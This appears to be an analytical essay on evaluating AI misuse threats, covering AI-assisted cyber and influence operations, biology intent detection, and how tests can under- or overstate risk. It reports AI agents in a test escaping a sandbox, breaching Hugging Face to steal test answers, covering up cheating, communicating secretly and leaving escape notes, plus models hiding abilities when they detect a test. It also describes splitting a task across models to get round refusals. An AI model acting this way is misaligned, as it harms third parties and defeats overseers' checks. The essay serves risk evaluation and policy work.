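The account with the highest score belonged to a group behind an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. According to the State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, the group was sponsored by the Chinese state and used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against roughly 30 targets, and the model carried out 80% to 90% of the operation. Guru and colleagues report that the group broke into government and critical infrastructure systems in several countries.

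The group scored 100, though it used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts and fewer than several low-risk ones. It differed from them in the software it had built around the model, which let Claude carry out one stage after another, examine the results and decide what to do next, with little human involvement.

ATT&CK has no category for this kind of coordination. The matching didn't reveal the gap because all 13,873 observations fitted the catalogue, which can record each step of an attack without showing whether a person or an AI chose it. This weakness is to be expected in a catalogue of past attacks, and Anthropic is now discussing new categories with MITRE.

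Guru and colleagues go further and argue that coordination has replaced technical skill as what separates high-risk attackers from low-risk ones. That is plausible, but much of their argument rests on this single campaign. In several of the most serious cases in Anthropic's next report, a person directed every step, which is a reason to be cautious about the claim.

### Whether advanced operations still need advanced attackers

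Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It covers seven kinds of harm, including cyber operations, influence operations and biological misuse. The cases test the common assumption, built into scales such as RAND's, that larger and more complex attacks require more people, money and expertise. Anthropic concludes that attackers no longer need to be sophisticated to carry out sophisticated attacks.

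Its clearest example is a French-speaking activist who worked alone and targeted European political parties, media organisations and think tanks. The activist broke into the systems of at least 14 of 42 targets and built a search service, with tens of millions of rows of data, that let anyone look up people affiliated with a political movement by name. On RAND's scale, one capable person working for several weeks belongs in the second tier, but the results look more like a team's work.

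The activist also ran the campaign for a month on stolen API keys, the codes that let software use a model and have the use billed to a customer's account. Stolen keys are a problem for any profile that describes attackers by their budgets, since someone with almost no money can use a lot of computing power if the victim pays. They also weaken monitoring, because the activity appears to come from a legitimate customer.

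Other cases make Anthropic's conclusion look too strong. A Chinese-speaking group that targeted about fifty organisations found several previously unknown flaws in a major security product. Two of its operators were undergraduates, but they were not novices. Both were studying computing, and one had interned at a security company and was applying for a job in offensive cyber operations.

Anthropic also has no comparison group, so its statements about how many skilled people an operation would once have needed are its investigators' judgements. The cases support a narrower claim, that a few people with some relevant knowledge can now do what used to take a larger team. In one criminal operation, AI agents did nearly all the work of collecting login data for more than 40 companies' systems in about 34 hours. The methods were mostly familiar, such as stolen passwords and deceptive emails. People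 still chose the targets, reviewed the results and found ways to make money from them.

This is close to what Rodriguez and colleagues predicted in early 2025, which was that AI would help attackers mainly with speed and scale. However, some groups now also use models to find unknown flaws.

Claude made writing articles almost effortless for influence operations, but their main obstacle was finding an audience. A French advertising agency used Claude to run about 70 fake news sites, which published at least 8,913 articles in around 20 languages. Most of the articles Anthropic identified attracted little visible interest. The operations that reached many real people relied on state media such as radio and television. Anthropic stopped some of these operations early, so they might have done better with more time.

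### Recognising intent in biology

Threat models often assume that a developer can identify hostile users and ban them. In many cyber cases this assumption is reasonable once investigators can see the whole account, because a ransom demand or a collection of stolen medical records has few innocent explanations.

The expectation is much weaker in biology. In the autumn 2026 Harvard Gazette interview *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, computer scientist Stephen Casper says that a model able to help with legitimate virology can probably also help someone create a harmful pathogen. A scientist and an attacker may need the same answers for most of a project. The scientist has no reason to explain why they are asking each question, and the attacker can lie about it.

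Casper thinks developers should monitor users and restrict those who ask more than one or two questions about biological hazards. This may well prevent harm, but it would mostly affect innocent people. Suppose 10,000 legitimate researchers and one attacker ask such questions, and a monitor flags 99% of attackers and 1% of researchers. It will flag about 100 researchers and probably the attacker, so roughly 99% of the people it flags will have done nothing wrong. An investigator who read the flagged conversations might still be unable to identify the attacker.

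A developer can instead check who the user is. Anthropic already runs a verification programme for cyber security so that people who defend systems can keep using its models for work that attackers also do. In biology, a developer could ask for proof that the user works at a recognised laboratory. This would stop most outsiders, but Zhang's radicalised graduate researcher, who has access to a university laboratory, would pass the check.

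Hostile users can also hide their purpose by changing their wording. One influence operation asked Claude to score a radio station's staff on criteria that included the political content of their articles. When Claude pointed out the political weighting, the operator gave the weighting a neutral label and kept the scores. Someone who knows how scientists write could probably hide the purpose of a research question in the same way.

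### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts more than two million open AI models, although nobody wanted them to. An agent is a model that can use tools and take a series of actions with little supervision. OpenAI was testing the cyber abilities of two of its models at the time. According to Rogoff's *The Canary in the AI Coal Mine*, the company had switched off many of the models' usual safeguards and placed them in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep them off the open internet. The agents escaped through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software.

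Rogoff reports that the models could probably have solved the problem inside the sandbox, but that breaking into Hugging Face was easier. According to OpenAI, the models broke in to take the test solutions from Hugging Face's database. The breach went undetected for days and apparently spread to a second firm.

One of the models reportedly left notes on how future AI systems could escape OpenAI's sandbox more easily. The agents also communicated secretly on message boards, according to Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, a later and generally sceptical essay.

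Threat models for misuse start with a person who wants to cause harm, so they did not cover this case. SaferAI's formula gave an expected harm of zero because the number of hostile actors was zero. An evaluator could have listed the agents' skill, time and access in a profile, but their aim came from the test itself. To cover such cases, an evaluator has to ask what the agents could gain by breaking the rules of the task.

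Communication between agents can make a sandbox much less secure. Suppose each of 1,000 agents has a 0.1% chance of finding a way out. There is about a 63% chance that at least one will. If the agents are isolated, probably no more than two will escape, but if they can share what they learn, all 1,000 may escape.

Commentators disagree about what the incident shows. Rogoff wrote in the weeks after it that the models had broken no explicit rule and had only found an efficient way to reach their goal. Breakthrough Journal accepts that the agents violated instructions and covered up cheating, but sees little evidence that they acted of their own volition. An evaluator doesn't need to settle whether the agents had anything like intentions, because either way Hugging Face suffered the same intrusion and a stronger barrier would have prevented it.

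The incident also shows that testing models without their safeguards is risky, because these versions are more dangerous than the product. It was one of many such incidents. Harvard Gazette reports that agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google breached hundreds of corporate and government systems during the year.

### What company records leave out

A developer sees only its own users, so a fall in recorded misuse could mean that safeguards have stopped attackers or only driven them elsewhere.

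The published cases are also only a selection. The 832 accounts are some of those that Anthropic banned during the year, and the company describes its September cases as the most notable and novel it has found, rather than typical ones. Such cases are good evidence that a kind of misuse can happen, but they are a poor guide to how often it does. The number of attackers is also uncertain, since one person may use several accounts and several people may share one.

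Some misuse goes undetected, and nobody knows how much. Anthropic first identified a Russian influence operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from outside researchers. Tips like this could help estimate how much is missed. Suppose a company's automated systems find 100 hostile accounts, outsiders report 60, and 20 appear on both lists. The automated systems have then caught a third of the accounts that outsiders reported. If they catch a third of all hostile accounts, there are about 300, and the two lists together include only 140 of them. The true total is probably higher, because attackers who evade one method are likely to evade the other.

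Interviews can reveal misuse that no company has reported. *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, in Homeland Security News Wire, describes a researcher's interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group. They said the group had used leading AI models since 2023 to improve its weapons, tactics and security. Few outsiders can check the events they recalled, and their accounts can't show how well the attacks would have gone without AI. Still, the group had apparently been using the models for years before many developers began to publish reports of misuse.

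The same article mentions a test by the US Government Accountability Office, which reported in November 2026 that four leading chatbots had produced viable plans for terrorist attacks when its investigators asked for them. The safeguards failed in this test, but the result does not add to the record of misuse because the people asking were investigators.

*Will generative AI fundamentally change terrorist threats*, an article from West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, is more sceptical. It argues that many predicted uses remain hypothetical, and that terrorists have usually preferred technology that is cheap, accessible, reliable and easy to adapt. That history is a good reason to doubt elaborate scenarios involving exotic weapons. It is a weaker reason to doubt that terrorists will use AI, because chatbots are already cheap and accessible, and the former Boko Haram members valued them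 for making familiar kinds of attack more reliable.

### Predicting the first major attack

Most of these comparisons are retrospective and rely on expectations that nobody wrote down precisely. In October 2026, however, Casper, Kamachee, Weinstock and colleagues (2026) published nine falsifiable predictions about the first major cyber, biological or chemical attack that AI enables. In *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, a paper from Harvard's Belfer Center, they imagine that a major attack has already happened and ask which mistakes by developers, distributors and governments might have led to it. They also include two hypothetical scenarios.

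In his interview with the Harvard Gazette, Casper defined a major attack as a terrorist incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. He took these figures from laws on frontier AI. A clear threshold makes scoring much easier, but counting only terrorism has some odd results. An extortion campaign that cost companies $2 billion would not count unless somebody classified it as terrorism. The Hugging Face incident would not have counted however much damage it did, because no terrorist was involved.

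Casper also described several of his own expectations. The table shows how someone could score them.

| Expectation | How to score it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The main dangers are biological, chemical and cyber attacks | Classify the first AI-enabled attack that passes the threshold | Conventional attacks must count too, or the prediction can't fail |
| The attacker will probably use an open-weight model or a poorly safeguarded closed one | Find out which model the attacker used | Somebody must rate the safeguards before the attack |
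| An open-weight model may match the cyber abilities of Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol by around Christmas 2026 | Give the models the same tests | The answer may depend on the tests |
| There are credible risks within months, or a year or two | Ask for the probability of an attack by a stated date | A credible risk may not lead to an attack |

The first expectation is less obvious than it looks, because the paper's predictions concern cyber, biological and chemical attacks and may not cover attacks with conventional weapons. Boko Haram's members described using AI for bombs and other conventional weapons, and such an attack could easily kill more than 50 people.

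The second prediction could become true by definition, because after a terrorist has used a closed model to kill dozens of people, almost everyone will call its safeguards poor. To avoid this, an independent group would have to rate the safeguards of each major model now and publish the ratings. The prediction would then fail if the attacker used a closed model that the group had rated highly.

The third prediction will be the quickest to check. It follows from Casper's estimate that open-weight models stay about six months behind. AISI's results suggest that an open-weight model could match the older models on separate skills but still fail at simulated attacks on whole networks, so a forecaster should choose the test before seeing the open-weight model's results.

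Somebody also has to decide whether AI enabled the attack. Casper mentions an attack in India in which people consulted models about making toxic compounds, but that doesn't show that the models helped. A workable rule might be to count an attack only if investigators find that the model helped with a step that would otherwise have stopped or seriously delayed the attacker. Investigators will often disagree about this, so forecasters should name the person or body that will decide.

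Anyone can check some outcomes without such judgement, for example whether an AI attack has led to an emergency debate at the UN Security Council. The State of AI Report, which grades its own predictions, notes that none has done so yet.

Even a clear prediction about the first major attack can be tested only once. If one forecaster gives a 60% chance that the attacker will use an open-weight model, another gives 30%, and the attacker uses one, the evidence favours the first forecaster by only two to one. Nine predictions about the same attack provide less evidence than nine separate tests, because the choice of model may determine several of the answers. Forecasts about the next 100 documented cases of serious misuse would be more informative. If about 60 of them involved open-weight models, the second forecaster would clearly have been wrong. Police and victims would have to report many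 of those cases, since developers rarely see how people use open-weight models.

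## Missed pathways and overstated threats

Comparing forecasts with outcomes across many cases of misuse would eventually show whether evaluators tend to miss threats or exaggerate them. Developers have to make release decisions before then, so evaluators have to look for both errors in their own reasoning. Guarding against one can easily make the other worse. For example, an evaluator who is afraid of missing a threat will consider more scenarios and assume more capable attackers, which also produces more false alarms.

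### Tests as a lower bound

A model that completes a task has shown that it can, but one that fails may lack the ability or may have been given poor prompts or tools. For this reason, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that tests establish a lower bound on a model's ability but no upper bound. In one of its examples, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the software flaws of a certain type in a 2024 test. When another team gave the same model better tools, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% with several attempts.

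Even the lower bound is hard to apply outside the test. A model that correctly answers 60% of a standard set of security questions will probably answer about 60% of similar questions correctly, but the problems in a real attack aren't drawn from a standard set. A real setting may also allow approaches that the evaluators never tried.

Barnett and Thiergart, who work at MIRI, think evaluators could in principle rule out misuse of an existing model, because they need to consider only what people can get it to do. Evaluators would have to be better than every attacker at finding routes to harm and at eliciting the model's abilities. Barnett and Thiergart consider it extremely likely that current evaluations don't meet this standard. The evaluators' main advantage is that they can use versions of the model without safety training or train one specifically for dangerous tasks. They lose that advantage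 if somebody steals the weights or the developer publishes them, so a safety case that relies on it also depends on the developer's computer security.

David Krueger, a machine learning professor at the University of Montreal, put the point more bluntly on 2 February 2026. He told Canada's House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe" (*Evidence*, 2026). He did not expect any amount of investment to change this in the foreseeable future. Krueger was talking about superintelligent AI, but Zhang applies his statement to the tests that developers run before releasing today's models, and cites Anthropic's difficulty in ruling out dangerous help from Claude Opus 4.6.

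### Failure by a wide margin

When a test doesn't find a dangerous ability, that is evidence that the model lacks it, though Krueger is right if showing that a model is safe means proving it. The strength of the evidence depends on how likely the test was to find the ability if the model had it. Suppose evaluators think there is a 50% chance that a model has a dangerous ability. If their test would detect the ability 95% of the time, not finding it lowers that chance to about 5%. If the test would detect it only half the time, not finding it lowers the chance to 33%.

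A wide margin makes detection more likely if evaluators measure it sensibly. Better tools were enough to raise GPT-4 Turbo's score from 5%, which looked like a clear failure, to 100%. A more useful measure than the score is the gap in difficulty between the tasks a model can do and the step an attacker needs. Suppose the step takes an expert 40 hours, the model can manage tasks that take an expert 10 minutes, and better tools could make its longest task four times as long. The model would then reach 40 minutes, still only a sixtieth of what the step requires. If it can already manage 20-hour tasks, the same tools would take it to 80 hours, well past the step.

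The margin of failure has to be wide on the parts of a task as well as on the whole. Barnett and Thiergart warn that a model that narrowly fails every part might pick up the missing skills from material in the conversation. Evaluators can partly check this by giving the model a good textbook or several worked examples and testing it again.

It also matters which attacker the evaluators need to outdo. Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluators can probably outperform amateurs, but doubt that they can match a state, whose abilities are secret and therefore hard to estimate. A state may not bother with a model that is no better than its own experts, but it might if the model could automate an attack at a scale people could not manage. When a model fails by a wide margin, that is therefore fairly good evidence about what novices could do with it, but much weaker evidence about what states could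 do. Krueger's warning matters most when a model fails narrowly, as has become common in cyber security.

### Tools that improve after release

A model's margin below a danger threshold can shrink after release even if the model stays the same, because people write better software around it. Suppose a model succeeds at a step in 2% of attempts, the developer's threshold is 10%, and better tools double the success rate each year. The rate will be 8% after two years and 16% after three. A developer that hosts the model can repeat the test and add protections, but one that publishes the weights has to guess before release how much future tools will raise the success rate.

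Developers also test for warning signs, which are less dangerous abilities that they expect to appear before a dangerous one, so that they have time to respond. Barnett and Thiergart object that nobody has shown that abilities arrive in this order. A single improvement in tools could produce the warning sign and the dangerous ability together. Even if the warning sign comes first, the developer may not test in time. If it appears three months before the dangerous ability and the developer tests every six months, a test has only a 50% chance of falling in between.

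### Help from several models

Evaluators usually test one model at a time. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) showed that this can miss attacks that combine models. A capable model with good safeguards will refuse a harmful request, while a weaker model with poor safeguards will accept it but can't fulfil it. An attacker can divide the work so that the capable model does the difficult parts, which look harmless, and the weaker model does the rest. The capable model never receives a harmful request, so the attacker doesn't have to defeat its safeguards.

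In one experiment, researchers tried to use AI models to produce a working program with a deliberate security flaw in each of 300 cases. Claude 3 Opus never succeeded alone. Llama 2 70B succeeded in 2% of cases alone, and in about 3% when the researchers divided the task but had it do both parts. The two models together succeeded in 43%. The 3% result shows that the gain came from combining the models, not just from dividing the task.

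Other combinations gained less. Mistral 7B went from 24% alone to 50% with Claude 3 Opus, while Mixtral 8x7B went only from 25% to 31%. One AI model wrote the questions and another judged the answers, and all the models are now old, so the 43% figure is weak evidence of the danger today. But the flaw in the testing method doesn't depend on the exact figure. Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B would both have passed if tested alone, Claude because it refused and Llama because it usually failed.

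Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical, since 20 models make 190 pairs. An evaluator could instead pair each new model with the most capable poorly protected model available. Jones and colleagues recommend continuing such tests for as long as a model is in use, because releasing another model can make an old one more dangerous. Safeguards help less here, because a developer that refused every type of harmless-looking request that might be part of an attack would mostly turn away legitimate users.

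### Models that recognise a test

Tests can also miss danger if a model behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested. Anthropic has reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 voiced this suspicion more often than the company's other recent models. Suppose a model complies with 2% of harmful requests when it suspects a test and 10% when it doesn't. If it is suspicious in 75% of test conversations and 5% of real ones, evaluators will measure a compliance rate of 4%, while the rate in real use will be 9.6%.

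Evaluators could count only the conversations in which the model voiced no suspicion. In this example, they would get 10%, which is much closer to the truth. But a model may be suspicious without writing it down, and the remaining conversations may differ in other ways, such as by containing simpler requests. The bias could also go in the other direction if a model helps more readily because it believes nothing in the exercise is real.

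A model that performs poorly on purpose poses a different problem, because it hides what it can do. Further training may reveal the hidden ability, but Barnett and Thiergart point out that this requires examples of good performance. Evaluators can train a model on known software flaws, for instance, but they have no examples of a type of flaw that humans haven't discovered. Barnett and Thiergart also discuss "honeypots", situations in which a model seems able to cause harm unnoticed. Honeypots can reveal a problem if the model takes the opportunity, but a model may also hold back because it has recognised the trap.

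This problem is somewhat smaller for misuse than it first appears, because a model that hides an ability from evaluators may also hide it from an attacker, unless it can tell the two apart. The Hugging Face incident is a reminder that evaluators also need to consider what a model might do when nobody is trying to misuse it.

### Claims that no observation can refute

The limits of testing seem to favour caution, but they also make excessive caution hard to correct. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, starts from the same imbalance as Krueger. A break-in shows that a system is insecure, but no observation can show that it is secure, because a break-in might still happen later. So no observation can refute the claim that a system is insecure. Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, had used a six-letter lowercase password at a large online retailer for fifteen years without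 incident. Anyone who had called it insecure could still say that the attack had not happened yet.

Herley was mainly concerned with how this affects security advice. A new attack, or even the idea of one, can justify adding a protective measure, but no amount of experience can justify removing one, so measures accumulate. Following all of them may be impossible. Someone with 100 accounts who uses a different random password of moderate strength for each would have to memorise the equivalent of the first 1,362 digits of pi. People also can't compare the measures to decide which to drop, because none has a measured benefit.

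AI safeguards can accumulate in the same way. Suppose a company adds a filter because a model "could help a sufficiently motivated attacker". An attack would show that the company needed the filter, but a lack of attacks wouldn't show that the filter was unnecessary, because it may have worked or the attacker may not have been motivated enough. Herley uses almost the same phrase as an example of a condition so elastic that nobody can show it was met.

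Herley's solution is to state the conditions and the period in which a difference should appear. Evidence could then disprove a claim such as "novices who use this model for eight weeks will complete the task at least twice as often as novices who use only the internet", which isn't possible with "this model is dangerous". Such claims are harder to test for rare events. If an attack affects one in a million users a year, researchers would need to follow millions of users for several years to see whether a security measure helps. Herley also accepts that a measure can be valuable even if it makes no visible difference for a long time, just as lifeboats go unused until a ship sinks. For catastrophes, it is therefore better to test claims about the steps that lead to them than to wait for the outcome.

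*Guarantees in Security* (2024) draws on the philosophers Karl Popper and Imre Lakatos to suggest that security claims should improve through counterexamples. This works well for claims that a safeguard is sufficient, since one successful attack refutes them, but it doesn't help with claims that a safeguard is necessary, which are the kind that worry Herley.

### Why detailed stories persuade

A threat scenario becomes more convincing as it gains detail, even though each added step is another point where it could fail. Psychologists call this the conjunction fallacy. If a scenario has ten steps, and each has a 70% chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened, every step looks likely, but the whole scenario has only about a 3% chance of happening.

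Noahpinion's *Here's how we're all going to die* tells a story in which an angry teenager in 2029 uses an AI model without safeguards to obtain engineered viruses, and civilisation collapses within months. The blogger puts the chance that AI-enabled bioterrorism will bring down civilisation at about 10%, "off the top of my head", and says he has not heard a convincing argument that the story is far-fetched. The lack of such an argument does not make the story likely, because it requires that the model's designs work, that a laboratory fills the order, that nobody notices, that the viruses spread as planned, and that every defence comes too late.

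The 10% figure covers every way AI-enabled bioterrorism might end civilisation, so multiplying the probabilities of the steps in one scenario would give too low an estimate. Repeated attempts also raise the chance that an unlikely scenario happens at least once. A sceptic can make any event look impossible by splitting it into enough steps and giving each a modest-sounding probability. Both sides should therefore defend the probability they give each step and the number of attempts they assume.

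A story can also seem more likely because many people tell it. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) asked AI leaders which risk worried them most, and almost all said a deadly pathogen. Axios described this scenario as plausible but not likely. The leaders agreed on which outcome they fear most, but a reader could easily mistake this for agreement that the outcome is probable.

Asking why the event hasn't happened already is a useful check. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, the researcher David Manheim says people should first ask why there is so little terrorism. Part of his answer is that most people don't want to commit it, and those who do rarely have the biological expertise and resources. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worries that AI will supply the expertise. Whether it can is a narrower question, which uplift trials can partly answer. The scarcity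 of people with the motive remains an obstacle whatever the trials find.

Homeland Security Newswire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* recommends examining capability, likelihood and consequence separately, because the severity of an outcome is weak evidence of its probability. Its model is the physicists who asked in 1942 whether an atomic explosion could set the atmosphere on fire. They calculated that the reaction could not sustain itself, and the first bomb test went ahead three years later. AI evaluators should follow this example, but they can rarely expect such a clear answer, because an attacker, unlike a natural process, can try something else when one method fails.

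### How caution compounds

Even without a vivid story, a series of reasonable choices can make an estimate far too high. In the invented example below, an analyst is unsure about five factors and doubles each one to be safe.

| | Best estimate | Cautious estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Actors | 50 | 100 |
| Attempts per actor per year | 1 | 2 |
| Chance of completing the first step | 10% | 20% |
| Chance of completing the second step | 5% | 10% |
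| Harm per success | $10 million | $20 million |
| Expected yearly harm | $2.5 million | $80 million |

Each cautious figure is only twice the best estimate, but multiplying the five together gives a result 32 times as high (2⁵). If the best estimates are correct, the analyst has made a moderate risk look very serious without making any assumption that a reviewer would find absurd.

Suppose each factor has a 10% chance of being at least double its best estimate and a 10% chance of being at most half. If the five factors are independent and their uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is a 10% chance that the total is more than about 4.7 times the best estimate. The chance that it is more than 32 times the best estimate, the result of doubling all five factors, is about 0.2%. The analyst meant to be as cautious about the total as about each factor, but was much more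 cautious about the total. The difference is smaller if the factors tend to rise together, for example because attackers are more capable than expected in every respect.

Compounding is especially easy to miss when several teams contribute. One team chooses an unusually able attacker, another draws out the model's maximum ability, and a third gives generous credit for incomplete answers. Management then sets a low threshold to allow for errors. Barnett and Thiergart recommend much more conservative limits than reliable tests would require. This is sensible if the test results are best estimates, but if they already include several allowances, the developer is counting the same uncertainty repeatedly. It would be better if each team reported its best estimate and the developer added one safety margin at the end.

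The same arithmetic can make a risk look too small. A developer eager to release a model could halve each of the five factors, again without any absurd assumption, and report 1/32 of the best estimate. The most optimistic and most cautious analysts' risk estimates would then differ 1,024-fold, even though their values for each factor differ only fourfold.

### The marginal-risk critique

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) is an influential criticism of overstated threats. It examined claims that openly available models would increase dangers such as cyber attacks and biological weapons, and concluded that existing research was not good enough to establish how much risk these models added beyond that of earlier technologies.

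The framework that Kapoor and colleagues propose makes analysts consider existing defences as well as existing tools. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting at Columbia University, lists its six steps:

1. Specify the threat model.
2. Analyse the risk that exists without open models.
3. Analyse the defences that exist without them.
4. Present evidence of the risk the models add.
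5. Analyse how difficult it would be to defend against that added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Accounting for defences can reverse a prediction about harm. Suppose criminals send a million deceptive emails and filters stop 99% of them, so that 10,000 arrive. If a model triples the number sent, 30,000 will arrive. But if the filters then improve to stop 99.7%, only 9,000 will. An analyst who looked only at what the model could write would have predicted a large increase in harm.

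Kapoor and colleagues found that earlier studies had often reached different conclusions because they covered different steps or relied on different assumptions. Openly available models support innovation and competition, spread power more widely and make AI easier to inspect, so restricting them because of a poorly supported threat would sacrifice these benefits.

Jasper Götting of SecureBio disputes the claim by some sceptics that models only repeat what people can find with a search engine. He told Transformer that there is a stark difference between receiving a complete answer and trying, probably unsuccessfully, to find the pieces. This is a reason to test what real people can do without a model, which the marginal-risk framework also encourages. The trials so far suggest that Götting is right about written work, but the effect on laboratory work remains uncertain.

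Jones and colleagues raise the more serious objection that assessing models one at a time can miss a model's largest contribution to misuse. In their experiment, Claude 3 Opus refused every harmful request, so on its own it appeared to add no risk. But for someone who already had Llama 2 70B, it raised the success rate by about 40 percentage points. The framework can account for this if analysts compare what an attacker can do with all available tools before and after a model's release.

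The remaining disagreement is about what to do while the evidence is poor. "Research has not established the added risk" does not mean the risk is low, although some readers may take it that way. Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, wants several layers of defence against AI-enabled biological weapons before anyone demonstrates that such weapons work. Noahpinion's *AI biosecurity* adds that because defences take time to build, planners should consider what AI will be able to do when the defences are ready. If a monitoring network takes three years to build, a test of today's models can't show whether it will be needed.

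A small chance of a very large loss justifies cheap precautions more easily than expensive ones. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of an attack that would cost $5 billion, which makes the expected loss $50 million a year. Halving the risk would save an expected $25 million a year. That justifies a measure costing $10 million a year, even though the attack will probably never happen, but not a restriction that costs the public $2 billion a year in lost benefits. Supporters of strict measures therefore need more evidence than supporters of modest ones, and both need a rough estimate of the probability.

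### The Breakthrough Journal essay

A November 2026 article in Breakthrough Journal raised a related objection. It was written by people who have spent much of their careers examining predictions of environmental catastrophe and who claim no special knowledge of AI. They have learned to check the pathway to a predicted disaster and the assumptions and arithmetic behind it. In their experience, new risks usually look more like old ones than people admit, and the useful responses are less sweeping and more readily available. This suggests strengthening existing defences if AI makes familiar attacks easier.

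The essay's best example is a 2025 RAND study of ways in which AI might cause human extinction. According to the essay, RAND ruled out extinction by nuclear war because there are too few usable warheads to kill everyone. But RAND considered it plausible that an AI could cause extinction by deliberately heating the climate, because it might secretly produce powerful greenhouse gases on a huge scale. The essay's objection is that an AI able to secretly take over so much industry might also be able to make more warheads. Reviewers from other fields can be useful because they don't need expertise in AI to see this kind of inconsistency.

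The essay also argues that every high-profile incident of AI agents misbehaving happened under conditions designed to test the models' limits. In the Hugging Face case, it says, OpenAI had disabled safeguards and given the agents impossible tasks and a nearly unlimited computing budget. The essay compares such tests to flying a prototype aircraft until something breaks, which reveals useful faults but doesn't show that passenger flights are about to crash.

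The criticism is stronger against predictions of extinction than against predictions of misuse. The essay says that criminals and governments can do terrible damage with software that has no will of its own, and it criticizes the debate about extinction for distracting from this danger. In the hundreds of accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse, people were directing commercially released models. The essay's reassurance about commercial models depends on reasonable safeguards, which users can often remove from open-weight models.

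Finding an inconsistency doesn't show that a threat is exaggerated, because someone still has to decide which assumption is right. If RAND had assumed in both cases that an AI could secretly take over industry, the nuclear scenario would have looked more dangerous, whereas assuming this was impossible in both would have made the climate scenario look less dangerous.

### Comparing the remedies

The simplest remedy for both errors is to write down the assumptions before testing. Zhang compares this to the plans that medical researchers publish before a trial, which make it harder to change the research question after seeing the results. A written list makes it easier for reviewers to notice that nobody considered attackers who use two models, or that the estimate already includes three safety margins. Reviewers still have to check the list for such errors.

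Independent teams are particularly good at finding omissions. If each of two teams finds 60% of the serious pathways and their searches are unrelated, together they will find 84%. In practice the figure will be lower, because teams with similar training tend to overlook the same things. Barnett and Thiergart propose that outside auditors test a model first, the developer tests it next, and the auditors then review the developer's work and test again. They want auditors to have the same access as the developer, including the ability to train the model further.

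Extra teams can also increase false alarms. If two teams each independently misjudge 10% of harmless pathways as dangerous, a developer that acts whenever either team objects will act on 19% of harmless pathways. The developer can reduce these false alarms by having a team look for the step at which each alleged attack would fail.

Developers can address overstatement more directly by reporting a best estimate beside the worst case. In the earlier example, the developer could report an expected yearly harm of $2.5 million, a 10% chance that the true figure is above about $12 million, and an extreme case of $80 million. A reader who saw only the $80 million figure would get a very different impression. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* combines numerical estimates with qualitative analysis, partly to show which premises experts dispute. It covers only individuals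 or very small groups who engineer a virus to start an epidemic, and acknowledges that other biological threats need separate analysis.

Insurers could make these estimates as well as developers. The US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, wants it to do the same for the most severe AI risks. An insurer that sold such cover would have a reason to be accurate, since it would lose money if its estimates were too low and customers if they were too high. But an insurer has no special knowledge of an event without precedent. AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* objects that numbers can make a guess look like the result of a tested method. It applies this objection only to estimates of existential risk and supports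 numerical forecasting in general. Estimates of misuse are easier to defend when they list their factors, although the factors with no data behind them are still guesses.

Incident monitoring supplies some of the missing data, and it can reveal a pathway that every team overlooked. It works best for frequent harms such as fraud. For rare catastrophes, a clean record is only weak evidence that the risk is low. If the chance of a major attack is 5% a year, there is still a 60% chance that none will happen in ten years. If the chance were 50% a year, the probability of ten years without an attack would be only 0.1%, so the same record would be strong evidence against an estimate that high. Monitoring can therefore correct extreme overstatement fairly quickly, but not a moderate error in either direction. Recording failed attempts would help, because they are more common than successes and show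 which step stopped the attacker.

Falsifiable predictions, such as the nine in *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, add a standard for judging what monitoring finds. They are most useful when developers and critics both make them. A developer that considers its model safe could predict that no paid tester with a $30,000 budget will complete a certain proxy task within six months, while a critic could predict that at least one in ten will. If nobody succeeds, the critic should lower their estimate, and if several do, the developer should strengthen its safeguards.

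Barnett and Thiergart want developers to halt development when a test result crosses a limit set in advance, at least until the developers can make a better case for safety. They worry that commercial pressure will otherwise lead to quick and incomplete fixes. Herley's argument suggests that developers should also commit to a standard of evidence for relaxing a safeguard. For example, a developer could agree to remove a filter if a year of tests showed that it did not slow attackers down. Without such a rule, developers will add a safeguard after each new scare and have no agreed way to tell which ones they can drop.
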